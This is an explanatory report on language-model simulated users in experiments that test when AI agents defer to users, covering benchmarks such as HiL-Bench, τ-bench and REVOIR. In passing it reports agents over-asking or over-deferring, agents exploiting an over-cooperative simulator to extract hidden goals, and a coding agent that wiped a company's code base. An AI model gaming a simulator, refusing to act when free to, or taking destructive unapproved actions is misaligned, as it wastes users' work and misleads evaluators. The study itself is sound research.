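# Language-model-simulated users as stand-ins for people in deference experiments

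## How a simulated user takes a person's place in a deference experiment

AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks for a user, such as searching, booking, buying, editing files and sending messages. The user's instructions rarely cover everything. When an agent cannot tell which of two things the user wants, it can pick one, or it can defer, which means leaving the decision to the user. A deference experiment measures whether an agent defers at the right moments.

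A deference experiment needs someone the agent can defer to. In most of these experiments, a second language model, called the simulated user, fills this role. The experimenters tell it what the user wants and instruct it to reply as the user would. The hidden goal is the information given to the simulated user but not to the agent, such as a preference, an intent, or a set of facts.

### Four ways of leaving a decision to the user

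*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reduces the agent's choice to three moves: do nothing, act at once, or defer to the human. In practice, an agent can defer in several ways. The most familiar is to ask a question to get a fact it lacks before acting.

An agent seeks approval later in the work, when it already has a plan to put to the user. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a task and a standing policy on which actions need permission. If the agent asks, it receives an approval, a denial or an approval with a change, and a checker then compares its actions with the policy. Models from five families almost never acted without the permission they needed (2 of 600 cases), and none took a denied action in 268 episodes. They were more likely to err by deferring too much. Their accuracy was 73.5% where the policy left them free to act and 99.7% where it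 required them to ask, although the gap varied with the type of task.

A user may also step in unasked, in which case deference means accepting a correction. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When it builds the walls too high and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other excess blocks. But corrections can be wrong, and an agent that obeys all of them may replace its own mistake with the user's. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) therefore uses simulated users to supply corrections in text-based household tasks, where the experimenters can check each correction against facts the agent cannot see.

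The last form of deference is accepting a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a task that an agent has already begun and records the agent's response. It is a practical counterpart to the theoretical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

### The assistance game

Most of the theory behind these experiments comes from the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on something only the human knows. Nobody has to instruct the robot to learn or the human to teach, because the robot's ignorance lowers the reward for both.

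Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapted the game to agents that converse. Their version is a tuple of six parts, ⟨*S*, {*A*ᵁ, *A*ᴬ}, *T*, Θ, *R*, *P*₀⟩:

- *S* is the set of states. A state holds both the condition of the outside world (a calendar, a kitchen, a code base) and the conversation so far.
- *A*ᵁ and *A*ᴬ are the actions open to the user and to the agent. They include messages, such as requests, questions, answers and corrections, and also acts upon the world.
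- *T* gives the probability of each next state after an action.
- Θ is the set of possible hidden goals. One of them, θ, is the user's.
- *R* is the reward that both players share: the worth of the final state given θ, minus the costs of getting there, such as the user's time spent reading and answering questions.
- *P*₀ is the prior, the probability of each hidden goal and starting state before anyone has spoken.

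The 2016 definition has one more part, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Solving the whole game means finding the best pair of strategies, which is hard because each player's best move depends on what the other will make of it. The usual way out is to fix the user's strategy. Write π(*a* | *s*, θ) for the probability that a user with hidden goal θ makes move *a* in state *s*. Once the experimenter has settled π, the user stops being a player. From the agent's side, a reply is one more chance event in its surroundings, like a search that may or may not return a result. What remains is a single decision-maker who can see *s* but not θ. Planning theory calls this a partially observable Markov decision process, and Laidlaw and colleagues use the equivalence to train their assistant. The agent holds a belief *b*, a probability for each possible goal, and revises it after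 every reply by Bayes' rule:

*b*new(θ) ∝ *b*old(θ) × π(reply | *s*, θ)

A language model with a prompt and a hidden goal is a fixed π in this sense, so an experimenter who uses one as the user makes the theorist's simplification in software. The agent's best plan is then the best plan for that simulated user, but it may be a poor one for somebody else.

A live second player can adapt its actions to what the robot will infer from them, which a fixed one may not do, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1.00. The robot infers that the human prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8, when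 50 of each would have been worth 50. A human who anticipates this makes one of each, losing 0.04 on the first two items but gaining 3.2 on the robot's. People similarly adjust what they say to what they expect the listener to conclude, but a simulated user does so only to the extent that its prompt and training produce that behavior.

### One episode, turn by turn

In an invented case, the agent manages a calendar and can book appointments at a dental practice. Before the conversation starts, the experiment's software draws a hidden goal for the simulated user, who wants to move Thursday's check-up to next week, would like a morning, and cares most about keeping the same dentist. The practice has two openings, Tuesday at nine with a different dentist and Wednesday at three with the usual one, and only the Wednesday opening fits the goal.

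The simulated user opens with a vague request to move the check-up to next week, in the morning if possible. The agent searches and finds both openings. It could book Tuesday, which fits everything the user has said but conflicts with the hidden goal, or it could ask whether the hour or the dentist matters more. If it asks, the simulated user answers from the hidden goal that keeping the same dentist matters more. The agent books Wednesday and the episode ends. The judge (the program or model that scores the outcome) then finds the right appointment in the calendar and awards the point.

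Some experiments also deduct points for questions. Suppose the right booking scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question loses 0.1. An agent that thinks the two openings are equally likely to suit the user expects 0.5 from acting and 0.9 from asking. If it were 95% sure of one opening, it would expect 0.95 from acting and do better not to ask. Both comparisons assume that the user's answer would tell the agent which opening is right.

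Who may end the conversation can also change the agent's best behaviour, even if the agent and the hidden goal stay the same. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran two versions of their question-answering test. In one, the agent's first answer was final. In the other, the simulated user could accept the answer or send a correction, which makes a wrong guess less harmful and asking a question less useful.

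The experiment works only if each party sees its own share and no more. The usual division is this:

| | Simulated user | Agent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Yes | No | Yes, or the outcome that follows from it |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | In some tests |
| Agent's searches and bookings | Usually only what the agent reports | Yes | Usually the final result |

Mistakes in dividing information between the simulated user and the agent can be mistaken for the agent's behaviour. Three task templates in *DelegationBench* at first omitted from the agents' prompts the text of the message they were meant to send. The affected runs almost always ended with the agent asking again after it had received approval, which looks like excessive caution. Once the prompts included the text, most of the model families carried out exactly what the user had approved.

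### What the simulated user is there to do

The simulated user in the dental example has only one task, which is to answer. Other simulated users have up to three, and a model that is good at one task may be bad at another.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell their simulated user to answer questions in one sentence, using only the background it holds, and to call a question irrelevant if the background has no answer. To accept or reject the agent's answer, the model gets a separate prompt and outputs yes or no depending on whether the answer matches what the user meant. After a no, another prompt requests a one-sentence correction that must not give the answer away. The simulated user is therefore a handful of prompts that share a hidden goal. Owoicho, Sekulić and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search*, similarly separated a searcher's answers from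 the searcher's feedback on results. They also gave their simulated user a patience value, a whole number that drops with each turn of feedback, and the conversation ends when it reaches zero.

When the agent proposes actions, accepting a proposal can mean granting permission, and designers differ on how far to trust a language model with that decision. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), the model simulating the user decides. It has one tool for accepting and one for rejecting, both available only while a proposal is waiting, and it is instructed to reject vague proposals. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a fixed program approves, declines or defers each request based on the proposed actions, the simulated hour, the user's persona and earlier decisions. The language model only puts the decision into words, and the software checks permissions against the recorded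 decision, so a carelessly worded reply cannot grant extra permissions. This design loses some of the variety of human consent, but it lets an experimenter attribute an unauthorised action in the log to the agent rather than to the simulated user.

The third job is rating. After the conversation, the simulated user fills in a questionnaire on matters such as how efficient the agent was and whether she would use it again. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats rating as a separate role from producing the user's turns. Rating also differs from the judge's job, which is to check whether the outcome fits the hidden goal. An agent that books the right appointment after six tiresome questions can pass that check and still get a poor rating.

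The agent may also contain its own model of the user, separate from the simulated user it faces. An agent deciding whether to ask or guess uses this model to predict what the user would say, and if the model is bad, the agent can fail even with a very clear user. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work through a case with toy blocks. A human wants one of two shapes, and the robot gives that shape a probability of only 0.25. The human places a block to the side. That is the single best move for the wanted shape but one of two equally good moves for the other, so a robot that models the human as building alone counts the move as twice as likely under the wanted shape. The odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3 and the probability from 0.25 to 0.4, which is still below one half, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. The human's only other sensible move, a block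 on top, would have pointed to the wrong shape from the start. The robot's model of the human therefore prevents the human from correcting it in time.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give their agent a user model that differs from the simulated user in the test, because otherwise the agent would be predicting the simulated user with a copy of it. The two are probably not fully independent, since both are language models following instructions and may share habits that people lack.

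### How experimenters build one

The simplest simulated user looks up stored answers. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026), a language model only decides whether the agent's question matches a stored gap in the task. If it does, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise, it gets a fixed reply that the question is irrelevant.

A looser design lets the simulated user choose its own wording but sets rules for what it reveals. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden fact only when a question matches it in meaning, reveals each fact only once, and deflects other questions without dropping hints.

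Role-playing simulators have more latitude. The experimenter gives a general assistant model a description of the user and tells it to play that person. A typical prompt, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), tells the model to follow a hidden instruction, reveal it gradually, invent nothing, and claim not to remember anything the instruction leaves out. This latitude caused a problem when the experimenters used the simulator for training. The simulator was so cooperative that it answered any open-ended question, such as whether there was anything to add, by disclosing the next piece of the goal. Agents soon learned to ask little else, and the experimenters had to write a stricter prompt for training.

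A fine-tuned simulator is a model trained further on messages from real users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built one because assistant models learn to write complete, well-ordered text, while users often put in partial effort and refine their requests as they go.

Long before these experiments, developers trained and tested telephone and booking systems against simulated users, which were programs that started each conversation with a random goal hidden from the system. In the best-known design, which *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) traces to work by Schatzmann and colleagues in 2007, the program kept a stack of things still to say and took the next few off the top at each turn. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) added a neural network to turn those items into sentences. *Neural Approaches to Conversational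 AI* (2018) identified the difference between simulated and human users as the main limitation of training systems this way.

### τ-bench

Much of the evidence on whether simulated users resemble people comes from one test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has an agent handle customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent has a database, tools for reading and changing the records, and a written policy to follow. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the original version, GPT-4 plays the customer. It receives its instruction and the conversation but none of the agent's work in the database, and it ends the episode by sending a stop signal.

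One instruction casts the model as Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. The agent has to discover the conflict, tell her the two amounts ($54.04 and $41.64) and let her choose. Yao and colleagues deliberately wrote the instruction so that it determines her choice. They rewrote each instruction after trial runs until they were confident that it allowed only one correct final database.

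That makes scoring mechanical. The agent earns 1 if the final database matches the expected one and its messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. This rule can miss failures of deference. Both policies require the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, but an agent that skips this step and happens to make the right change still earns 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. So a τ-bench score reflects whether the agent found out what the customer wants, and only indirectly whether it waited for her to agree.

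A person can replace the simulated user without changing the rest of the test. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 participants and gave them the customers' instructions for all 165 tasks, keeping the same agent and scoring rule. Any difference in results should then come from the user. However, the participants were also playing a role. A person told to be Mei Davis is given her goal in writing and has no money at stake, so the study compares the simulated user with a human role-player, who is not quite the same as a real customer.

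### Three views of the substitution

Researchers can disagree about what an experiment with simulated users shows. One view is that simulated users are good enough for comparing agents. Every agent meets the same hidden goals and the same user, so the user's oddities should affect all of them about equally, and the better agent should still do better. A more sceptical view is that claims about people require experiments with people. How often an agent should ask depends on how users answer, so if simulated users answer differently, the result applies to them rather than to people. A third view is that the problem is role-playing rather than simulation itself, and that a simulator built from records of what real users wrote and did can stand in for them if someone has first checked it against people.

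## The case for simulated users: known goals and repeatable tests

An experimenter needs to know what the user wanted to judge whether an agent was right to ask. With real people, this is often hard to know. Someone who dislikes the result may have explained herself badly, changed her mind halfway, or had no preference until she saw the result. A simulated user's goal is text that the experimenter wrote or chose, so the experimenter knows what it is. Researchers who rely on simulation base much of their case on this advantage.

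Knowing the user's goal lets researchers tell a good decision from a lucky one. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard coding tests give the same mark to an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement as to one that asks about it. For HiL-Bench, they took coding and database tasks, made three to five pieces of information in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and ran every task under three conditions: with full information, with the gaps and no way to ask, and with the gaps and a tool for asking. A human customer could not go through the same request three times as if each were the first. The first condition shows whether the agent can do the work, and the second shows how far it would get by guessing. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within three attempts on 90.7% with full information and on 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask.

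*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses the same advantage in image generation. The researchers break a detailed description of a photograph into separate details, hide between 1 and 15 of them, and have a model write the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own description and is scored on the share of hidden details it recovered. Assistants that could not ask questions still recovered 14 to 18% by guessing, which gives a rough baseline for how much of a score does not come from asking.

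Simulated users also make agents easier to compare, because every agent can meet the same user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set their simulated user to pick the most likely next word every time, which removes most of the variation between runs. Trinh and colleagues chose an open model with fixed weights so that another team can run the same simulated user years later. The argument is that a simulated user who is too polite will be too polite to every agent, so the agents' ranking will not change.

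Simulation also allows an experimenter to change one trait while keeping the rest fixed, whereas no recruiter could find two groups of people who differ only in patience. Pranav M R and colleagues built a patient user, who answers every question, and an impatient one, who differs only in when he stops. The chance that the impatient user answers no more than *b* questions is (*b*/*B*)^1.5, where *B* is the largest number the assistant may ask. With a limit of ten, he answers at most five about 35% of the time. The experimenters guessed the exponent without measuring anyone's patience.

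The two training runs in that study used roughly 150,000 episodes. When the same team later worked with people, the median round took 7.1 minutes and the pay was $12 an hour. At those rates, 150,000 rounds would take about 17,750 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work, and cost $213,000 in wages. Even with enough money, repetition would be a problem, because the training method compares 32 attempts at the same request by the same user, and by the second attempt a person already knows what is coming.

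Simulation also spares people from dealing with an agent that has barely learned anything. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to clarify what a user wants from a research report before another agent spends perhaps half an hour producing it. After the first stage of training, their agent repeated itself, asked irrelevant questions and reacted stubbornly to feedback. A user would have found this annoying, and in other settings the harm could be greater. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about a coding agent that wiped a company's code base during a test run. This seems to be the least disputable part of the case, and it supports using simulation for training and early tests. It gives little support for using simulation in the last test before release, when the agent is supposed to be fit for people to use.

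### Limiting what the simulated user can reveal

These advantages depend on the simulated user behaving as designed. A language model that talks freely may give the goal away, contradict it or invent a new one, and then the agent is no longer dealing with the known goal. Designers therefore restrict the model, sometimes severely.

HiL-Bench is at the strict end, since its simulated user can only return a stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Its 300 tasks contain 1,131 gaps. Trinh and colleagues calculate a score called Ask-F1 from two proportions:

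precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks six questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its Ask-F1 is 73%. Another agent resolves the same four gaps but asks fifty questions. Its recall is still 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 falls to 14.5%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything or by asking one safe question and guessing the rest.

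GPT-5.5 ranked first of the ten models on the leaderboard, with an Ask-F1 of 53%, and completed 29% of tasks. All ten are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Trinh and colleagues also found that the models made different kinds of mistakes, which a success rate alone would not have shown. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked 1.7 questions per task and found 23% of the gaps, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 and found 59%, but only about a third of its questions were relevant.

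Even with this restriction, the language model makes mistakes. Measured against human annotators, the model that matches questions to gaps had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it missed about one good question in eleven. If such errors are independent, an agent that asks four perfect questions about four gaps has a 31% chance of being told at least once that a good question is irrelevant. It can rephrase the question, but the rejection counts against the agent's precision, and it cannot complete the task without resolving every gap. Trinh and colleagues added phrasings to the weakest tasks until recall on each passed 85%. Matching errors may still explain some of the agents' apparent poor judgement, but they could hardly account for a fall from 91% to 39%.

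HiL-Bench also has no tasks that need no questions, whereas VagueBench, the test in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, includes some. VagueBench uses 250 real queries to a commercial assistant, each in three versions: complete, with the purpose blurred, and with most of the details removed as well. In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and ideally with a private room, but types only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulator's prompt lists each hidden fact, the question topics that reveal it and the reply to give, so a question about spending reveals the budget. If one question covers two facts, the simulated user gives both.

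On the vague versions, seven models without special training asked a question first at most 10.8% of the time. Prompting one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask raised its rate from 1.6% to 38.4% when only the purpose was unclear, but the prompted model also asked questions on 42.8% of the complete queries. After further training, it asked on about 90% of vague queries and 5.2% of complete ones. The experimenters could count both missed and unnecessary questions because they had removed the information themselves.

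It is less clear whether the vague queries call for a clarifying question. Two human annotators thought so in at least 96% of cases, but they saw the complete query next to the vague one. Anyone who knows about the business dinner can see that the agent should have asked, but someone who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might reasonably list five restaurants and let the user narrow them down.

The rule on double questions also shows where the argument about a common user can fail. The rule sensibly stops the simulator from making an efficient question look inefficient. But it also rewards agents that put two questions into one, when a person may well answer only the second half. Favouring one style of asking could change which agent scores highest. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* acknowledges more broadly that its simulated user leaves out partial answers, changes of subject and refusals, so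 the gains are probably an upper bound.

Luo and colleagues divide the work between fixed rules and a language model. Software first measures how similar the agent's question is to the conversation so far and to the list of hidden intents. It flags the question as repetition if it is too close to an earlier one, and as irrelevant if it is too far from every intent. The language model uses the list to answer only the questions that pass both checks. The replies are more natural than those in HiL-Bench, but somebody has to choose the two similarity thresholds.

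### An audit for leaks

An agent in training will exploit a simulated user that reveals too much if doing so raises its score, most obviously by asking a broad question that draws out several facts at once. To check for this, Pranav M R and colleagues audited 667 of the patient user's answers to each of two assistants, one trained with that user and one with the impatient user. A language model counted the hidden details in each answer and judged whether the assistant had asked for them.

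| | Assistant trained with patient user | Assistant trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details in an answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of answers that revealed at least two | 31% | 20% |
| Details the assistant asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Details the assistant asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Details the simulator volunteered | 1% | 3% |

The averages are close to the intended one detail per answer, and the simulator almost never volunteered anything. Pranav M R and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants earned their scores by asking. That seems right about unprompted details, but the averages are less reassuring about broad questions. With an average of 1.06, nearly a third of the answers still contained two or more details, although the simulator was instructed to give one at a time. In about four cases out of five, the assistant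 had named the subject (the sign, say) without specifying a property (its colour or condition). The trained assistants' questions were also at least 20 words longer than the untrained assistant's.

The audit did not cover the untrained assistant, so it cannot show whether training taught the assistants to draw more out of each answer. The auditing model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also played the user, so it may have judged its own habits leniently. Still, this kind of audit is easy to run and catches a failure that is not visible in a final score. It would be harder with human users, because nobody has a complete list of what they might have revealed.

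### A rule for asking or acting

REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), an agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, is the most complete example of what simulation makes possible. The value of information is how much an agent can expect the outcome to improve if it learns something before acting.

Many agents instead ask until they are sure enough of what the user wants. The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to ask. In the dental example, the agent might be very unsure whether the user prefers reminders by text or by telephone. Asking would reduce its uncertainty about her, but the answer wouldn't help with this task, because the agent would book the same appointment either way.

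When answering ambiguous questions, REVOIR writes down five guesses about what the user means and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions. For each one, it uses its own user model to predict the reply under every guess, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would be. Finally, it compares two values:

*V*ask = E[*V*act after the answer] − cost of the question − cost of the answer

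*V*act = expected net reward of acting now + E[net reward of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction]

E is the average over the replies the agent predicts. If *V*ask is larger than *V*act, the agent asks; otherwise, it acts. If its first action is final, no correction is possible, so the second part of *V*act disappears.

The correction term can change whether the agent should act or ask. When the booking was final, with two equally likely dental appointments and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, acting was worth 0.5 and asking 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong booking, also at a penalty of 0.1, the agent is right at once half the time and right after one correction the other half, so acting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The agent should then book first and let the user object. If the penalty for a correction is 0.3, perhaps because the practice charges for changes,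 acting is worth only 0.85 and the agent should ask.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, assuming that it will act as soon as it has the answer. In the question-answering test, the main settings put no penalty on agent messages of up to 100 words or user messages of up to 50, and the penalty rises steadily beyond those lengths. A fifth short question therefore adds no more penalty than the first, though most people would probably mind it more.

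The test, CondAmbigQA, consists of 2,000 ambiguous questions with several possible meanings each. Someone who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the film of 1947 or the remake of 1994. The simulated user holds one of the meanings, and a language model scores the agent's final answer between 0 and 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that values any reduction in uncertainty, and with ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each move and decides for itself when to ask. These are the results with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, under the main settings:

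| | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, user may correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Values reduced uncertainty | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| Has the right answer in advance | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

Here REVOIR scores about as well as ReAct but interrupts the user less, taking roughly half as much of their attention. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it also gave better answers than ReAct, which asked very little. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not help ReAct identify missing information. Above the low reasoning setting, ReAct asked hardly anything and seems to have used the extra effort to polish its answer.

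REVOIR relied on the user's corrections when they were available. With the most generous word limits, allowing corrections reduced the total from 5.57 questions to 3.85 questions and corrections (2.58 questions and 1.27 corrections). The total rose for every other method, and it rose slightly for REVOIR under the tightest limits, from 1.94 to 2.24.

Knowing the user's hidden goal makes it possible to score deference, but the scoring rules still have to measure the right thing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered immediately than when it used any of the interactive methods. When asked the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four different versions. The rules do not deduct points for length or for meanings the user did not have in mind, so an agent could score well by covering every meaning instead of choosing between asking and guessing.

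The second test, ADAPT, takes place in a simulated kitchen described in text. The agent prepares a meal for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and its score is the share of preferences it satisfies. Without any examples of other users, REVOIR scored 49.5% for held-out users, about the same as an agent that always asks, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it scored 56.0%. An agent trained specifically to ask in this kitchen scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR achieved its scores even though it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other agents could ask as they went along.

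### A user who brushes questions off

REVOIR's predictions come from a user model that always gives a useful reply if it can. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA with a less helpful simulated user. On each turn, this user had a 20% chance of replying with one of four stock phrases, such as "Just go with your best guess." They left REVOIR's own user model unchanged, so its predictions did not account for these replies.

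When its first answer was final, REVOIR gave the best answers with both Llama models. When the user could correct it, REVOIR with the smaller model came within 0.004 of the version that values reduced uncertainty, while asking about half as many questions. With the larger model, it had the best score and the fewest interruptions. When the experimenters raised the chance of a brush-off in steps from 30% to 90% with the smaller model, the two methods that keep an explicit list of guesses remained steady, while the ReAct agents got visibly worse.

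This is a good example of changing one trait at a time. No experimenter could ask human participants to ignore exactly 70% of questions at random and otherwise behave normally. But the agent is built to benefit from answers, so it is odd that it loses so little when nine out of ten never come. Part of the reason may be that, on the small model, answering at once scores 0.495 and REVOIR scores 0.537, so even an agent that learned nothing from the user could lose only about 0.04. The brush-offs also give the agent no information, but they never point it to the wrong meaning, as a hasty or confused person might. And they occur at random, whereas people are presumably more likely to brush off a question that is long, tedious or comes after several others.

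### How well the simulator matches human verdicts

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked one part of their simulator against people. They recruited nine annotators at their university and kept the responses of eight. Each annotator read 20 logged conversations as if they were the user, with a note of what that user had meant, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Ten of the conversations were the same for everyone. The researchers combined the verdicts on these and dropped one that ended in a tie, which left 89 conversations for comparing people with the simulator.

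| | Simulator satisfied | Simulator not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person satisfied | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Person not satisfied | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 71 | 18 | 89 |

The simulator and the people agreed on 72 of 89 conversations, or 81%, which the experimenters describe as a high level of agreement. But people were satisfied in 74 of the 89, so a simulator that accepted every answer without reading it would have agreed with them 83% of the time. The difference of two conversations is not statistically significant, but a figure that such a simulator can match is not good evidence that the real one judges like a person.

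The simulator's verdicts do carry some information, since people rejected 44% of the answers it rejected and only 10% of those it accepted. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.37 for this table. The annotators were unanimous on only six of the ten shared conversations, so no simulator could have agreed with every annotator.

The bottom row of human verdicts matters most for an experiment on deference. It covers the 15 cases in which the agent had failed a person and needed correcting. In 7 of them, the simulator accepted an answer that a person would have objected to. With 15 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 25% and 70%. The simulator made the opposite error, rejecting an answer that a person accepted, 10 times. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues attribute six of the simulator's stricter verdicts to answers that looked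 fine but conflicted with the hidden meaning. In these six, the simulator arguably kept to the goal more faithfully than the person did, but didn't react as a person would.

The 81% agreement also depends on how the experimenters chose the conversations. They sampled separately from those that the simulator accepted at once, accepted after clarification and never accepted, so the mix in the sample may differ from the mix in the full experiment. Agreement was 90% where the simulator accepted but 44% where it did not. A sample with more rejections would therefore have produced a lower overall figure for the same simulator.

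The annotators only read past conversations. None of them answered the agent's questions, wrote corrections or decided to stop. The pilot therefore tests the simulator's decision to accept or reject, but not its replies, which determine whether asking was worthwhile. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe testing with real users, "and their idiosyncrasies", as an important next step before anyone deploys the agent.

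## The case that simulated users do not behave as people do

A simulated user is part of the agent's surroundings, so changing the user changes the test, even if the agent, the openings and the hidden goal stay the same. In the dental example, asking was worth 0.9 and guessing 0.5. Suppose now that a share *w* of users never reply to the question, and that a check-up nobody books scores 0. Asking is then worth (1 − *w*) − 0.1, which beats guessing only while *w* is below 0.4. An agent trained on a user who always answers would still ask, and if half of its real users never replied, it would average 0.4 when it could have had 0.5 by guessing.

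Zhou and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people. They write that an agent that does well with a simulator has shown only that it can handle that simulator. This limit matters because there is some reason to expect that simulated users don't behave much like people.

### An assistant cast as a customer

Developers train assistant models to be clear, polite and helpful, but a model playing a user may have to be vague, curt, bored or mistaken. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, blame this training for how simulators differ from people, including their "superhuman" knowledge. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, adds that the training data contain very few examples of people losing interest, such as one-word brush-offs, stalling or silence.

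If this is right, a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models more closely resembled human customers if they had higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two assistants gave the better answer. Resemblance rose reliably with rating only among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 out of 100 for resemblance, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. A direct test would compare the same model as a simulated user before and after its assistant training, but neither Chen nor Zhou and colleagues ran one.

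### What Zhou and colleagues measured

Zhou and colleagues apply the roboticists' term "Sim2Real gap", meaning the difference between a simulator and the world, to simulated users. Three separate groups of people each played the customers in the 165 τ-bench tasks, which gave 495 human conversations. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation. Both the human and the simulated customers filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

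The researchers scored the customers' messages on four aspects of behaviour, mostly by matching words and patterns:

- Communication style covers the length of messages, the share with three words or fewer, polite wording, dashes and repetition.
- Information pattern covers how many words and identifiers (order numbers, email addresses) the customer supplies, and how much of the text comes in the first two turns.
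- Clarification covers signs of uncertainty or certainty, questions, and pushback such as "are you sure?"
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach, which the program detects from words such as "instead".

Each aspect contains several measures. To compare a simulator's figure *M* with the human figure *H* on one measure, the researchers use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

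Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

It is 100 when the two figures are equal and falls towards 0 as one dwarfs the other. GPT-4o used polite wording in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, so the coefficient is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3, or 47.6. Four of the contrasts for GPT-4o come out like this:

| Share of the customer's turns | GPT-4o | People | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% | 6.7 |
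| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% | 47.6 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 66.7 |
| Change of approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61.1 |

The first two rows are what one would expect of an assistant playing a user. The third is more surprising, because GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did. In one task, a person who wanted to exchange a luggage set asked whether that was possible. GPT-4o, in the same role, wondered whether it was cursed with bad luck and said it was crossing its fingers. So simulated users sometimes seem to overact rather than express themselves too clearly.

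This matters for deference because an agent may have to decide more often whether to ask again or act on what it has when the user is a person. In one task, about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later could not say which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

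In an airline task, the agent pointed out that a booking did not seem to match the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to this one anyway. When the agent pulled up a booking for the wrong route, the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" and later repeated it. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their findings, so the examples do not show how often such exchanges occur.

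### The User-Sim Index

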